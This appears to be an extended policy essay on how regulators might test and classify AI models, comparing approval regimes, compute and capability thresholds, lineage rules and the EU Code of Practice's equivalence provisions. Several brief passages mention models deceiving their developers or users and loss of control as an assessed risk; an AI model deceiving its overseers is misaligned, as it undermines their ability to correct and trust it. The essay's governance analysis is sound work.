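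In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a documentation rule based on this. They surveyed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Almost all had a model card, a document that describes the model, but only 376 had any fields specific to safety.

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card whose contents apply "only to this specific release". Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update or replace the card with new evaluations. They could refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. Even after a change that looks minor, they would have to at least spot-check the main safety scenarios. Developers would adopt the template voluntarily and fill it in themselves. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers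 may be tempted to report selectively, and hope that outside audits and checks by the hosting sites would limit this.

The card makes numerical test results optional and gives priority to lineage, which covers the models the new one came from and whether its developers distilled another model or used one to generate training data. Lineage is useful because no tester can try everything, and a tester who knows that model B came from model A knows which faults to look for first.

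### Approving models one at a time

A safety card informs people, but it doesn't stop a release. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines a stronger option called approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. The testing requirement and the power to withhold approval make each other more effective. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than their own, and a company with more products on the way has good reason to keep the regulator's trust.

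A drug company has to register a new molecule before it begins human trials, test it in stages and submit a large file of results. After approval, the regulator may ask for more studies or withdraw the drug. Under a similar system for AI, the hospital supplier would have to register B before release, run the tests the regulator specified, submit the results and wait for a decision.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a regulator could define what counts as a distinct AI product. A drug's molecule is the same in every pill, but fine-tuning, new tools or changes to the surrounding software can all alter a model's risks. It is unclear which of these changes should create a new product that needs its own approval. A model trained from scratch might also resemble an existing one so closely that it doesn't count as new.

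The definition also affects what regulators can learn. They can detect a rare fault in a hip implant because they can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who have the same one. If every variant of an AI model counts as a separate product, each has its own incident record, which may be too small to reveal a fault.

A regulator could define each model version as a separate product. That would be precise, but every patch, such as Anthropic's early change to Fable 5's safeguards, would then need its own approval. A definition that ignored small patches would be more practical, but findings about the old version would then apply to the new one without a test. Either way, somebody has to decide how much change requires a new approval, so even a rule about individual models depends on judging how similar two versions are.

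A regulator might also approve model A and never see the version that somebody else makes from it. The people who adapt models often have less expertise than the original developer and know less about how the model works. Carpenter and Ezell don't think these problems make approval impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they expect that better tests and lighter rules, such as compulsory reporting, could help prepare for an approval system.

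### Too many models, too little time

Han and Takahashi's search found about 2,700 derivatives of just four small models. Testing each for 1,000 hours, as outside testers did with Fable 5, would take about 1,350 people a full year. Automated tests take much less work, as Hawkins and colleagues' study of 357 models shows, but they include only questions somebody has already thought to ask.

A model can also be replaced before a 90-day review of it ends. Kim answers that tests of medical AI need not take as long as drug trials. A public body could keep a shared collection of recent patient data and run many models on it at once, without recruiting new patients each time. The collection would have to stay out of the models' training data, or they could score well because they had already seen the answers.

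Some testing in real clinics would still be necessary, because even an unchanged model that does well in one hospital may do worse in the next. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for radiology, of which 70 did worse on data from outside their original source, a few of them by more than 20%.

To reduce delay, the FDA already lets a company describe its planned updates in its first application and then make them without applying again. Kim distrusts this approach for AI, because the BERT experiments suggest that nobody can promise how a retrained model will perform. The FDA encourages companies to validate their models but sets no explicit standard for doing so. A plan that committed the company to specific tests and pass marks for every update would meet much of Kim's objection.

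The objection about evasion is more serious. Suppose a regulator finds A unsafe, and its developer retrains it from a different random start and releases the result as A2. If findings apply only to the model that was tested, the regulator has no finding against A2. The developer could also train 20 copies and submit the one with the best score. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* shows how misleading that score could be. Among the 1,000 copies of the smaller BERT, the top 15% on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09 points on another, so their high scores on the first set were almost entirely luck.

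Requiring approval before release deals with most of this. A2 could not go on sale until it passed, and the regulator could begin with the test that A failed, using questions the developer had not seen. Without this requirement, judging models separately would protect developers more than the public, because each new variant would be presumed safe and stay on the market until somebody found the fault again.

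Starting A2's evaluation with the test that A failed gives A's result some influence over how A2 is assessed. A defender of individual judgement can accept this, because the three premises rule out A's failure as proof that A2 is unsafe but allow it as a reason to check whether A2 is.

### Matching the tests to the risk

Defenders can also reply that not every model needs the same amount of testing. Chae and colleagues suggest that obligations should increase with a model's capability and risk, with the spot-check as the minimum. Kim proposes something similar for medical devices. An AI device could still rely on comparison with an earlier product, called a predicate, but only if it performed at least as well as the predicate on recent data that it had not trained on. This would be less than a full clinical trial, but it would base the comparison on measured performance instead of design.

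Scaling the level of testing to each model solves much of the cost problem, but somebody has to choose that level before the results are in, and the easy ways of choosing have a poor record. General ability scores, tests in English and makers' descriptions all failed to identify some of the models whose safety had changed most. A supplier who judged by purpose alone would have only lightly tested the coding model that lost 13.5 points.

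A better method is to base the amount of testing on what a model could do if its refusals failed completely. That depends mostly on its abilities, which a copy usually inherits, so one thorough test of the original could determine how much testing its copies need. A fine-tuned copy of Mythos 5 would need extensive testing even if the new training data were harmless, while a spot-check could be enough for a copy of a model too weak to help an attacker much. Copies trained on subjects such as malicious code or pathogens should get more testing, because that training can add dangerous abilities.

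That exception makes the number of full evaluations manageable. But it also means the regulator sorts models into groups by capability and uses a finding about the original to decide how closely to examine the copies. Individual testing would still show whether each copy's refusals work, but a rule for the whole group would set how much testing each copy gets.

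## The case for rules that cover a whole class

A regulator that looks at what a group of models can do before deciding how closely to test each one is already using a weak class rule. A stronger rule applies legal duties to every model that meets a stated criterion, whether or not anyone has examined that model.

Most models will never get a thorough outside test, and the main attraction of class-wide rules is that they cover these models anyway. Under such rules, the hospital supplier has duties from the day model B is released. If duties began only with a finding, the supplier would have none until somebody examined model B, which may never happen with thousands of derivatives in circulation.

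A class rule also treats rival models alike. In June 2026 the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the other models that, in Anthropic's tests, reproduced the same exploit. An order covering every model with that ability would have had to include those rivals or state a difference that justified exempting them, which outsiders could have checked.

A rule that covers a whole class is also harder to escape. The June letter listed models by name, so it might not have covered a retrained model sold under another name. A rule for all models above some level of ability covers that model without anyone having to prove where it came from.

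Finally, a class rule can apply to a model before that model has failed. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that much of the value of regulating the most advanced AI lies in helping governments and the public understand dangerous properties before they clearly emerge. A duty that starts only when someone reports a fault comes too late for that.

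The case for class-wide rules depends on the test that defines the class. If developers can easily keep their models outside the class, they can avoid the rule as they would one that lists models by name. If the test is based on the wrong trait, the rule will treat different models as if they were alike. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed tests based on training compute, capability, use, lineage and the developer, each of which leads to different errors.

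### Training compute

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than a tenth of that number, 10²⁵, and gives its developer extra duties on evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

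The EU presumes that a model trained with more than a set amount of compute has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal test is the capabilities themselves, so a developer may argue that a model above the threshold lacks them, and the European Commission may designate a model below it.

According to an article in Tech Policy Press, compute appeals to lawmakers because it is measurable, tied to expensive hardware, and known to the developer before training starts. A developer can therefore prepare for the extra duties before the model exists.

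But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that also set its threshold at 10²⁶ and that the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Such models also do better when they have more time to think, so part of their ability comes from computing power used only after a user asks a question.

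A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models cross it, and regulators with few technical staff have to spread their attention over all of them. SB 1047 included a second condition meant to prevent this, that the training compute cost at least $100 million.

Even how to count training compute is open to dispute. Suppose a developer spends 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations on training a model and another 0.4 × 10²⁶ on generating synthetic data for it. The EU Act's preamble counts synthetic data, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. California's definition mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications but not synthetic data, and without it the total is 0.7 × 10²⁶, below the state's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs and about models that continue learning after release. They expect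 different states to answer these questions differently, and some developers to arrange their accounts to stay just under the limit.

Compute is still useful. The Tech Policy Press article recommends it as an administrative screen, paired with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training. A screen only has to identify models that need a closer look, and compute can do that reasonably well if regulators can add the models it misses.

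### Measured capability and the order of 2 June 2026

If the concern is what a model can do, an alternative is to measure that. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), took this approach. President Trump instructed officials to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities within 60 days, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

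The same officials had to design a voluntary framework. It would let a developer ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

A capability test would cover a small model that was good at hacking and exclude a huge one that was not. But nobody can test a model before it exists. This test also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen.

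Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on it. But a developer then can't work out alone whether it is covered, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA has treated two rivals alike, even though equal treatment was one of the main reasons for having a class rule.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Company staff reviewed the result in meetings at the White House on 4 August. According to people briefed on those meetings, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

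"State-of-the-art" is an odd test for danger because it is relative. A model could leave the class when a better one appeared, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal as before. The EU's comparison with "the most advanced" models has the same weakness.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that these models did not yet match the best American products. Still, Fortune (2026) points out that the exclusion seems to exempt the models Washington worries about most, the Chinese releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was among the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 in June.

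The exclusion has a practical defence. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy describes the framework as a way for companies to cooperate before release, which was never going to work with Chinese developers. Restricting the use of their models would take other tools, such as trade blacklists. This explains the boundary of the class, but the boundary depends on what the government can negotiate rather than on what the models can do. It may also change, since officials told companies on the day of the White House meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, a report for the Daily Signal.

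The definition was no clearer a month later. A source quoted in a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in September, summed up the government's message to developers as "you know what I mean", meaning that they know when they are making a frontier model. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). When Conner (2026) reviewed the position in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October, the government still had not released the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered.

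Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the arrangement. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which he also wrote, argues, much as the Cato Institute does, that the framework is voluntary in name only, and attributes this to what every developer saw happen to Anthropic in June. OpenAI said that it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July it reportedly received approval for a wide launch. That decision was about one model. When the test for membership in the class is secret and the key terms are vague, a class rule can turn into a series of private negotiations, and developers lose the predictability it should give them.

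### Intended use

The EU AI Act has a second set of classes, based on what a system is for. Its high-risk list includes systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons", along with others in education, credit, policing and border control. The FDA similarly sorts devices by medical purpose. This approach makes sense because the same model can do far more harm when it is used to decide who gets a job interview than when it is used to suggest recipes.

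A rule that covers a whole class also makes clear which other products some findings may apply to. If one product for screening job applications marks down older applicants, that is a reason to test every product sold for the same purpose, even if they share no weights, because they may have learned from similarly biased hiring records.

But a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use. A manager may rank job applicants with a product that its developer sold as a writing assistant. The Act partly addresses this by making a company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use responsible for it as if it were the original provider, but the regulator still has to discover the new use. A test based on use can also cover too much, since two products with the same purpose may influence the outcome to very different degrees. The Act therefore exempts some systems that perform only narrow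 or preparatory tasks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that use-based rules can burden developers as much as rules about models do, because the cost of compliance discourages customers. They add that use-based rules may miss the most serious dangers of advanced AI. A criminal who asks a model for help with a cyberattack does not declare that purpose beforehand, and a model that deceives its own developer may do so before anyone has put it to use.

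### Lineage, and how state laws treat derivatives

A class based on lineage covers the models that developers made from a given model. The June order appeared to cover such a class, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, although the government may have had a separate reason for each. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, is a clearer example. Besides models above the compute threshold, it covered any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the new model's computing cost more than $5 million. The clause targeted a real gap, because a developer can distil much of a model's ability into a new one with far less computing power than the original needed.

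The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that would bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins describe the amended law as using the same 10²⁶ compute threshold as California and Illinois, and mention no separate provision for distilled models. If compute is now the only test, New York's law covers a distilled model only when that model's own training meets the threshold.

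California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, counts the computing operations used in a model's original training together with those used in any later "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If A took 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and its developer uses another 0.2 × 10²⁶ to turn it into C, the total passes the law's threshold of 10²⁶, so C is a frontier model although A was not. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The law therefore deals reasonably well with a developer's own successive versions.

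The law does less about copies that other people make. Its duties fall on a "frontier developer", which must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes A for a few thousand dollars doesn't meet that test, even if the resulting model contains all of A's training. The law also has no clause on distillation. Rival model D, secretly distilled from A, would be judged on its own compute and could have many of A's abilities without being a frontier model.

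European rules leave a similar gap. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning rarely comes near that. Yet in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues and by Hawkins and colleagues, small amounts of harmless fine-tuning changed what a model would refuse. Because such changes use so little compute, the laws mostly don't cover the derivatives whose safeguards are least certain.

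A pure lineage rule would close the gap by including all of A's descendants, but that would include every harmless one, such as a compressed copy that sorts a shop's emails. The rule would also depend on developers honestly recording where each model came from, and a developer that had distilled a rival's model in violation of the rival's terms would be unlikely to do so.

### Regulating the developer instead

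Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude from the problems with regulating models or uses that the law should regulate companies. They propose rules that apply to any developer whose annual spending on AI research, or on computing power, exceeds a set amount. In mid-2025 they estimated that five to ten American companies were working at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The regulator would therefore have a short list and wouldn't need to count the computing operations that went into each model. Such a rule would have covered o1-mini simply because OpenAI made it. It would also cover a model that such a company used internally and never released.

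They add that some risks don't come from any particular model. AI products combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend on how the parts fit together. A company may also lose research secrets to a spy, or employ someone who sabotages its safety systems. Rules about models don't easily cover these risks. American law already regulates banks and insurers as institutions, partly because their products change too fast for product-by-product rules.

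California partly uses this idea. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies but can miss one with an unusually capable model. A spending test does the same, and it also misses an individual who downloads a model and trains away its refusals. It can also subject a large company's harmless experiments to the same rules as its most dangerous product. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other rules will still be needed, and they don't propose theirs for narrow systems such as software that processes insurance claims.

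The more basic difficulty is that a finding must still be applied to particular models. When officials received the Amazon report, knowing that Anthropic was a regulated company would not have helped them much. They still had to decide whether the report counted against Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the law recognised only developers, they could have restricted either everything Anthropic sold or nothing. The hospital supplier also receives any fault in A's weights along with the weights, but it is too small to be covered.

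Ball and Ramakrishnan can answer most of this, because their proposal concerns what should trigger regulation, and they allow for requirements about particular models within the wider regime. But those requirements would still have to define which models they cover, so the problem of drawing a class would recur within that regime.

Some findings, though, should apply to the developer. If a dangerous fault reached the public because a company skipped its own safety tests, all the models it released under the same procedure are suspect, even if their weights differ. A gap in a single filter doesn't cast the same doubt on the company's other models, so regulating companies works best when the finding is about how a company behaves.

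### What if the class is too broad?

Kim's criticism of the FDA shows that even a regulator with decades of practice can group very different products together. The head clamp shares a risk class with the Therac-25, although a clamp has no software that could deliver a lethal dose of radiation. Kim also objects that, among newer products, software concerned with snoring has the same risk level as software concerned with stroke. An error about snoring will usually do limited harm, whereas a missed stroke can kill or disable the patient within hours. The same controls will therefore be either too strict for the snoring software or too weak for the stroke software.

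Part of Kim's explanation is that institutions stretch old categories to fit new things. In the late 1980s the FDA decided to treat medical software as a device, which he compares to classifying methods of peeling potatoes as kitchen appliances. The academic Vincent Brannigan had told Congress in 1986 that officials saw software as "some kind of new bedpan" and would treat it like everything else they regulated. Kim thinks this description was unfair to the staff but accurate about the institution. Decades later the FDA put AI in the device category too, because software was already there.

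The compute thresholds could become outdated in the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. SB 1047's supporters mostly defended the figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Three states have since written the figure into law.

The harm done by a badly drawn class depends on what follows from membership. If a fault in one model meant withdrawing every model in its class, a class drawn too widely would take sound products away from their users. But a rule can instead require developers to test every model in the class, without presuming any fault. After the Amazon report, a regulator with the right powers could have ordered every developer with a model above a certain level of hacking skill to try the same prompts and report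 the results within two weeks. OpenAI would not have been under suspicion, and a good result would have ended the matter for its model. If the class had been too wide, some companies would have run an unnecessary test.

How broad the class should be depends on what the rule requires. If a rule only requires testing, leaving out a dangerous model is usually a worse mistake than including a safe one, so the class can be broad and somewhat crudely defined. A rule that restricts or withdraws products needs a much narrower class, or evidence about each model in it.

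The reply doesn't justify every broad category. Even a testing duty has to fit the product, since it would be pointless to ask the maker of a head clamp to validate software it doesn't have. The cost of the same minimum tests can also be trivial for OpenAI but a serious burden for a hospital supplier with ten employees. And products under the same duty can be held to different standards. The regulator could require the makers of both the snoring and stroke software to test their products on recent patients' data, but demand a far lower error rate for stroke.

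A testing duty does not settle how the regulator should treat a model whose results are pending. If three of the five models in a class have failed the same test and results for the other two are pending, class membership is too crude a reason either to restrict those two or to leave them alone. The regulator would need to know how closely they resemble the three that failed.

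## The case for letting findings pass between similar models

Suppose one of two untested models is a compressed copy of a model that failed, while the other comes from a different company and has no known connection to the others. A regulator would be right to worry more about the copy. Some rules build on this judgement by applying a finding about one model to another once somebody has shown that the two are alike in relevant ways. They stop applying the finding to the second model if it turns out to be wrong about the first.

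The main argument for applying findings to similar models is that repeating every test wastes scarce expertise. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four dangers: help with biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A team that spent 20 days on each would need 80 working days per model, or more than three years for ten releases. If nine of the ten were smaller or lightly changed versions of the tenth, the team would spend most of that time confirming what it already knew.

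Qualified teams are also hard to find, and the code provides for developers who look for an outside evaluator and fail to find one. In July 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, held a workshop on how to judge evaluators' skill and independence. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office chose 20 organisations from a public call, though that is not a count of the whole field. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the code's drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the EU's compute threshold within a few years. If outside teams have to test all of them from scratch, they will have less time for the few that can do something new.

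All of this depends on what counts as showing that two models are alike. The EU code has a detailed answer.

### What a developer has to show

Under the rules in Appendix 2 of the code's safety chapter, a developer compares one model version with another separately for each risk, so a model can qualify on manipulation but fail on cyberattacks. The European Commission's official web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives 10 July 2025 as the publication date and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

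The comparison starts from a safe reference model. The code sets three conditions for one:

1. Its developer has completed the full risk assessment, judged the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office a report. A model that was on the market before the code appeared is excused from this condition.
2. The company making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models, and for any other model if the company has everything it would need to assess it fully, including the weights.
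3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable.

Another model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore a minor gain in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
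3. The developer knows of no difference between the two models that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think it greater.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in what it knows about the reference.

In the hypothetical case, these conditions would help little with model C, the next version of A. Developers usually release a new version because it is more capable, so C would score too high to qualify. Model D's developer could not use A as a reference because it has no access to A's weights. The conditions are mostly irrelevant to the hospital supplier's model B, because a supplier that only lightly fine-tunes a model usually has no developer's duties to be excused from. The conditions mainly help smaller models from the same company. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives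 the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can put most of its effort into Opus.

A reassuring safety result can pass to a weaker or equal model, but hardly ever to a stronger one. This rule suits dangerous abilities, which a weaker model is less likely to have. If experts have tried hard to get Opus to help with a pathogen and failed, they have some reason to expect the same result from a smaller model with the same training data and lower scores.

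The reference model must also be safe, since a model can closely resemble a dangerous one. Some developers' safety policies contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let them go further than they otherwise would if a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to keep such clauses for exceptional circumstances. A developer who invokes one is arguing that its model adds little to an existing danger, which may be true even if the model is not safe.

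### What the comparison excuses

According to the FAR.AI talk, the developer would have "very few specific things to do" on Sonnet and Haiku. The text is less generous than that. The developer of an excused model must still identify its risks, run its own evaluations, report serious incidents, and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison. The code lifts four duties:

- having independent outsiders evaluate the model before release;
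- giving outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards;
- updating the report every six months, a duty that applies to a company's most capable models;
- publishing a summary of the report.

The six-monthly update lapses only if the model qualifies on every risk the developer has identified.

These exemptions save the evaluators' time, as the argument from scarcity requires, but they also remove most of the ways an outsider could discover that the comparison was wrong. If a developer mistakenly treats Haiku as no more dangerous than Opus, no independent team has to test Haiku, and the developer doesn't have to publish even a summary of its reasoning. The AI Office sees the reasoning but doesn't have to approve it before the model goes on sale. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report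 up to 15 business days late.

Much therefore depends on the AI Office, whose enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and order corrections. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models.

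It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff to check the answers. The code's drafters wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from November in which several campaign groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. An equivalence claim is one such self-declaration, and the AI Office could check it fairly easily by rerunning the benchmarks on both models.

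### Could an excused model become a reference?

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, then releases a slightly stronger model, A1, on the grounds that it is similarly safe. It then compares A2 with A1, and A3 with A2. American medical device law allows such chains of comparisons. The danger is that small differences add up, and the last model may differ greatly from the one the developer fully assessed, even if each comparison is accurate.

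If each release may score *d* points above the one before, the *n*th release may stand *n* × *d* points above A. If the developer must compare every release with A itself, none may stand more than *d* above it. With an allowance of 2 points:

| Release | Most it can exceed A if compared with the previous release | Most it can exceed A if compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 points | 2 points |
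| A5 | 10 points | 2 points |
| A10 | 20 points | 2 points |

This is the worst case. If the differences were random, with some releases slightly weaker and others slightly stronger, they would partly cancel out. Ten random steps with a standard deviation of 2 points typically end up about 6 points from the start. But developers try to make their models better, so the steps will tend to go in the same direction.

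The code seems to rule chains out, because a reference model must have completed the full assessment. Appendix 2 also refers to an excused model's "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which implies that the model has not completed it. But a lawyer could argue that it has, because the exemption from outside evaluation is part of the rules for the full assessment, and a developer that followed those rules has arguably completed the process. The developer will also have sent in a report.

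The stricter reading is better. Under the chapter's recitals, every measure should be interpreted in light of its aim, which is to assess and reduce risk, and a chain would let developers avoid assessment indefinitely. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the part of the code about who in a company is responsible for risk. It could settle this point with a few similar sentences on Appendix 2.

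The code leaves a clearer gap for models that were on the market before 10 July 2025, which can serve as references without any assessment under the code. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reports that the rules become enforceable for existing models only in 2027. A developer could therefore justify a new model by comparing it with an old one that the AI Office cannot yet require anyone to assess.

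This gap matters less every month for dangerous abilities. The drafters' statement named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of mid-2025. By late 2026, a new model that scores no higher than o3 on cyberattack benchmarks adds little to what attackers can already do. More than a year of public use has also produced some evidence about the old models, even if nobody gathered it systematically. The gap is more worrying for tendencies such as deceiving users, because a model can match o3's ability scores and still deceive people more often.

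### The same problem in European device law

Article 61 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation also lets a maker use clinical data from another maker's device if the two devices are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent. They must have similar designs, specifications and conditions of use, put the same materials in contact with the same tissues, and treat the same condition in similar patients. Any remaining differences must not have a clinically significant effect on safety or performance.

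MDCG 2020-5, the official guidance on these claims, applies this to software by having the maker compare the algorithms' working principle, performance and purpose. The maker does not have to show that the code matches. Kim's objection to comparing the designs of neural networks applies here too, so the maker has to rely mostly on measured performance.

The regulation is strictest about implants and Class III devices, and there it differs from the AI code on several points.

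| | Implants and Class III devices | EU code for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the claim before sale? | A notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to certify devices | Nobody outside the company |
| Can the reference be a rival's product? | Only under a contract that gives continuing, full access to its technical documentation | In practice, only with access to the weights and everything else a full assessment needs |
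| Can the reference predate the rules? | Not if it is a rival's, because its clinical evaluation must meet the regulation's own requirements | Yes |
| What happens after sale? | The maker must plan further clinical studies | The company monitors the model, but need not give outside evaluators access |

The two systems treat rivals' products in much the same way, and with good reason, since a company that sees only a competitor's published results cannot tell whether the two products differ in some way that matters. For AI, even the published results may be of little use. GovAI found that developers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Under the access rule, companies will seldom use each other's products as references, since few would open their files to a competitor. This loses some of the efficiency that justified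 transferring findings, though an independent laboratory with confidential access to both models could recover part of it.

The last row of the table is the hardest to defend. Device law requires more evidence after sale from a maker that provided less before it, while the AI code relaxes outside scrutiny at both stages. A developer could easily keep outside access open for excused models, and evaluators who thought the comparison was sound could work on something else.

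### Two cases from Anthropic

Developers were already relying on earlier results before the code took effect. In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 without a full assessment under its own safety policy. The policy required one only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to be fully assessed. Roughly, that meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power) or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither threshold compared with Opus 4, but still ran some of its tests for dangerous abilities.

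Opus 4 met the code's conditions for a reference model: it was Anthropic's own model, it had gone on sale before the code appeared, and Anthropic had assessed it thoroughly. But Opus 4.1 solved 74.5% of the problems in a standard coding test, against 72.5% for Opus 4, so Anthropic would have needed the code's allowance for minor gains. This would be easy to justify for biological weapons, which have little to do with coding skill, but would take more argument for cyberattacks.

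Anthropic's policy had two features that the code could adopt. It compared each new model with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of 2-point gains would eventually trigger another full assessment. Its six-month limit, which Appendix 2 lacks, meant that a comparison expired even if the scores had barely changed.

In the other case, Anthropic applied Mythos 5's results on malicious attacks to Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards. Applying those results easily meets the code's conditions. A broader claim that Fable 5 is as safe as Mythos 5 would be much harder to support, because the code counts the release strategy and the number of users as sources of risk. Anthropic would have to show that Fable 5's classifiers offset the added risk of opening the model to everyone.

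### When the original finding falls

Suppose testers discover that model A, which several smaller models have used as their reference, can help a novice make a pathogen after all. The code gives the developer six months to find another reference for those models or carry out everything it had skipped. If the developer released models as quickly as Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5, it could release two more before the deadline.

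During the six months, other parts of the code still require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, or add safeguards, if its risk is no longer acceptable. But the developer makes that judgement, possibly without any outsider having examined the model.

A single deadline also treats different situations alike. A reference might lose its status because a licence expired and the company can no longer inspect the weights. The excused models haven't changed in that case, so six months seems reasonable. If A lost its status because it failed a test, the developer should run the same test on every model that relied on A, which would normally take days. The developer should also have to include that test in any comparison with a new reference. Otherwise, the developer could replace A with a model that nobody has tested for the same fault.

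The code has a separate, looser rule for bad news about similar models. Developers must take account of serious incidents and near misses involving any "similar model". A model can count as similar if developers assume from public information that it has materially similar abilities and tendencies, so they don't need a rival's weights. A relevant incident can require them to reconsider their own model's risk assessment, but it does not count as proof that their model is unsafe.

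Applying a favourable finding to another model should require strong evidence that the two are similar, because it removes a check. A plausible resemblance is enough for an unfavourable finding, which only adds a check.

### Do benchmarks capture behaviour?

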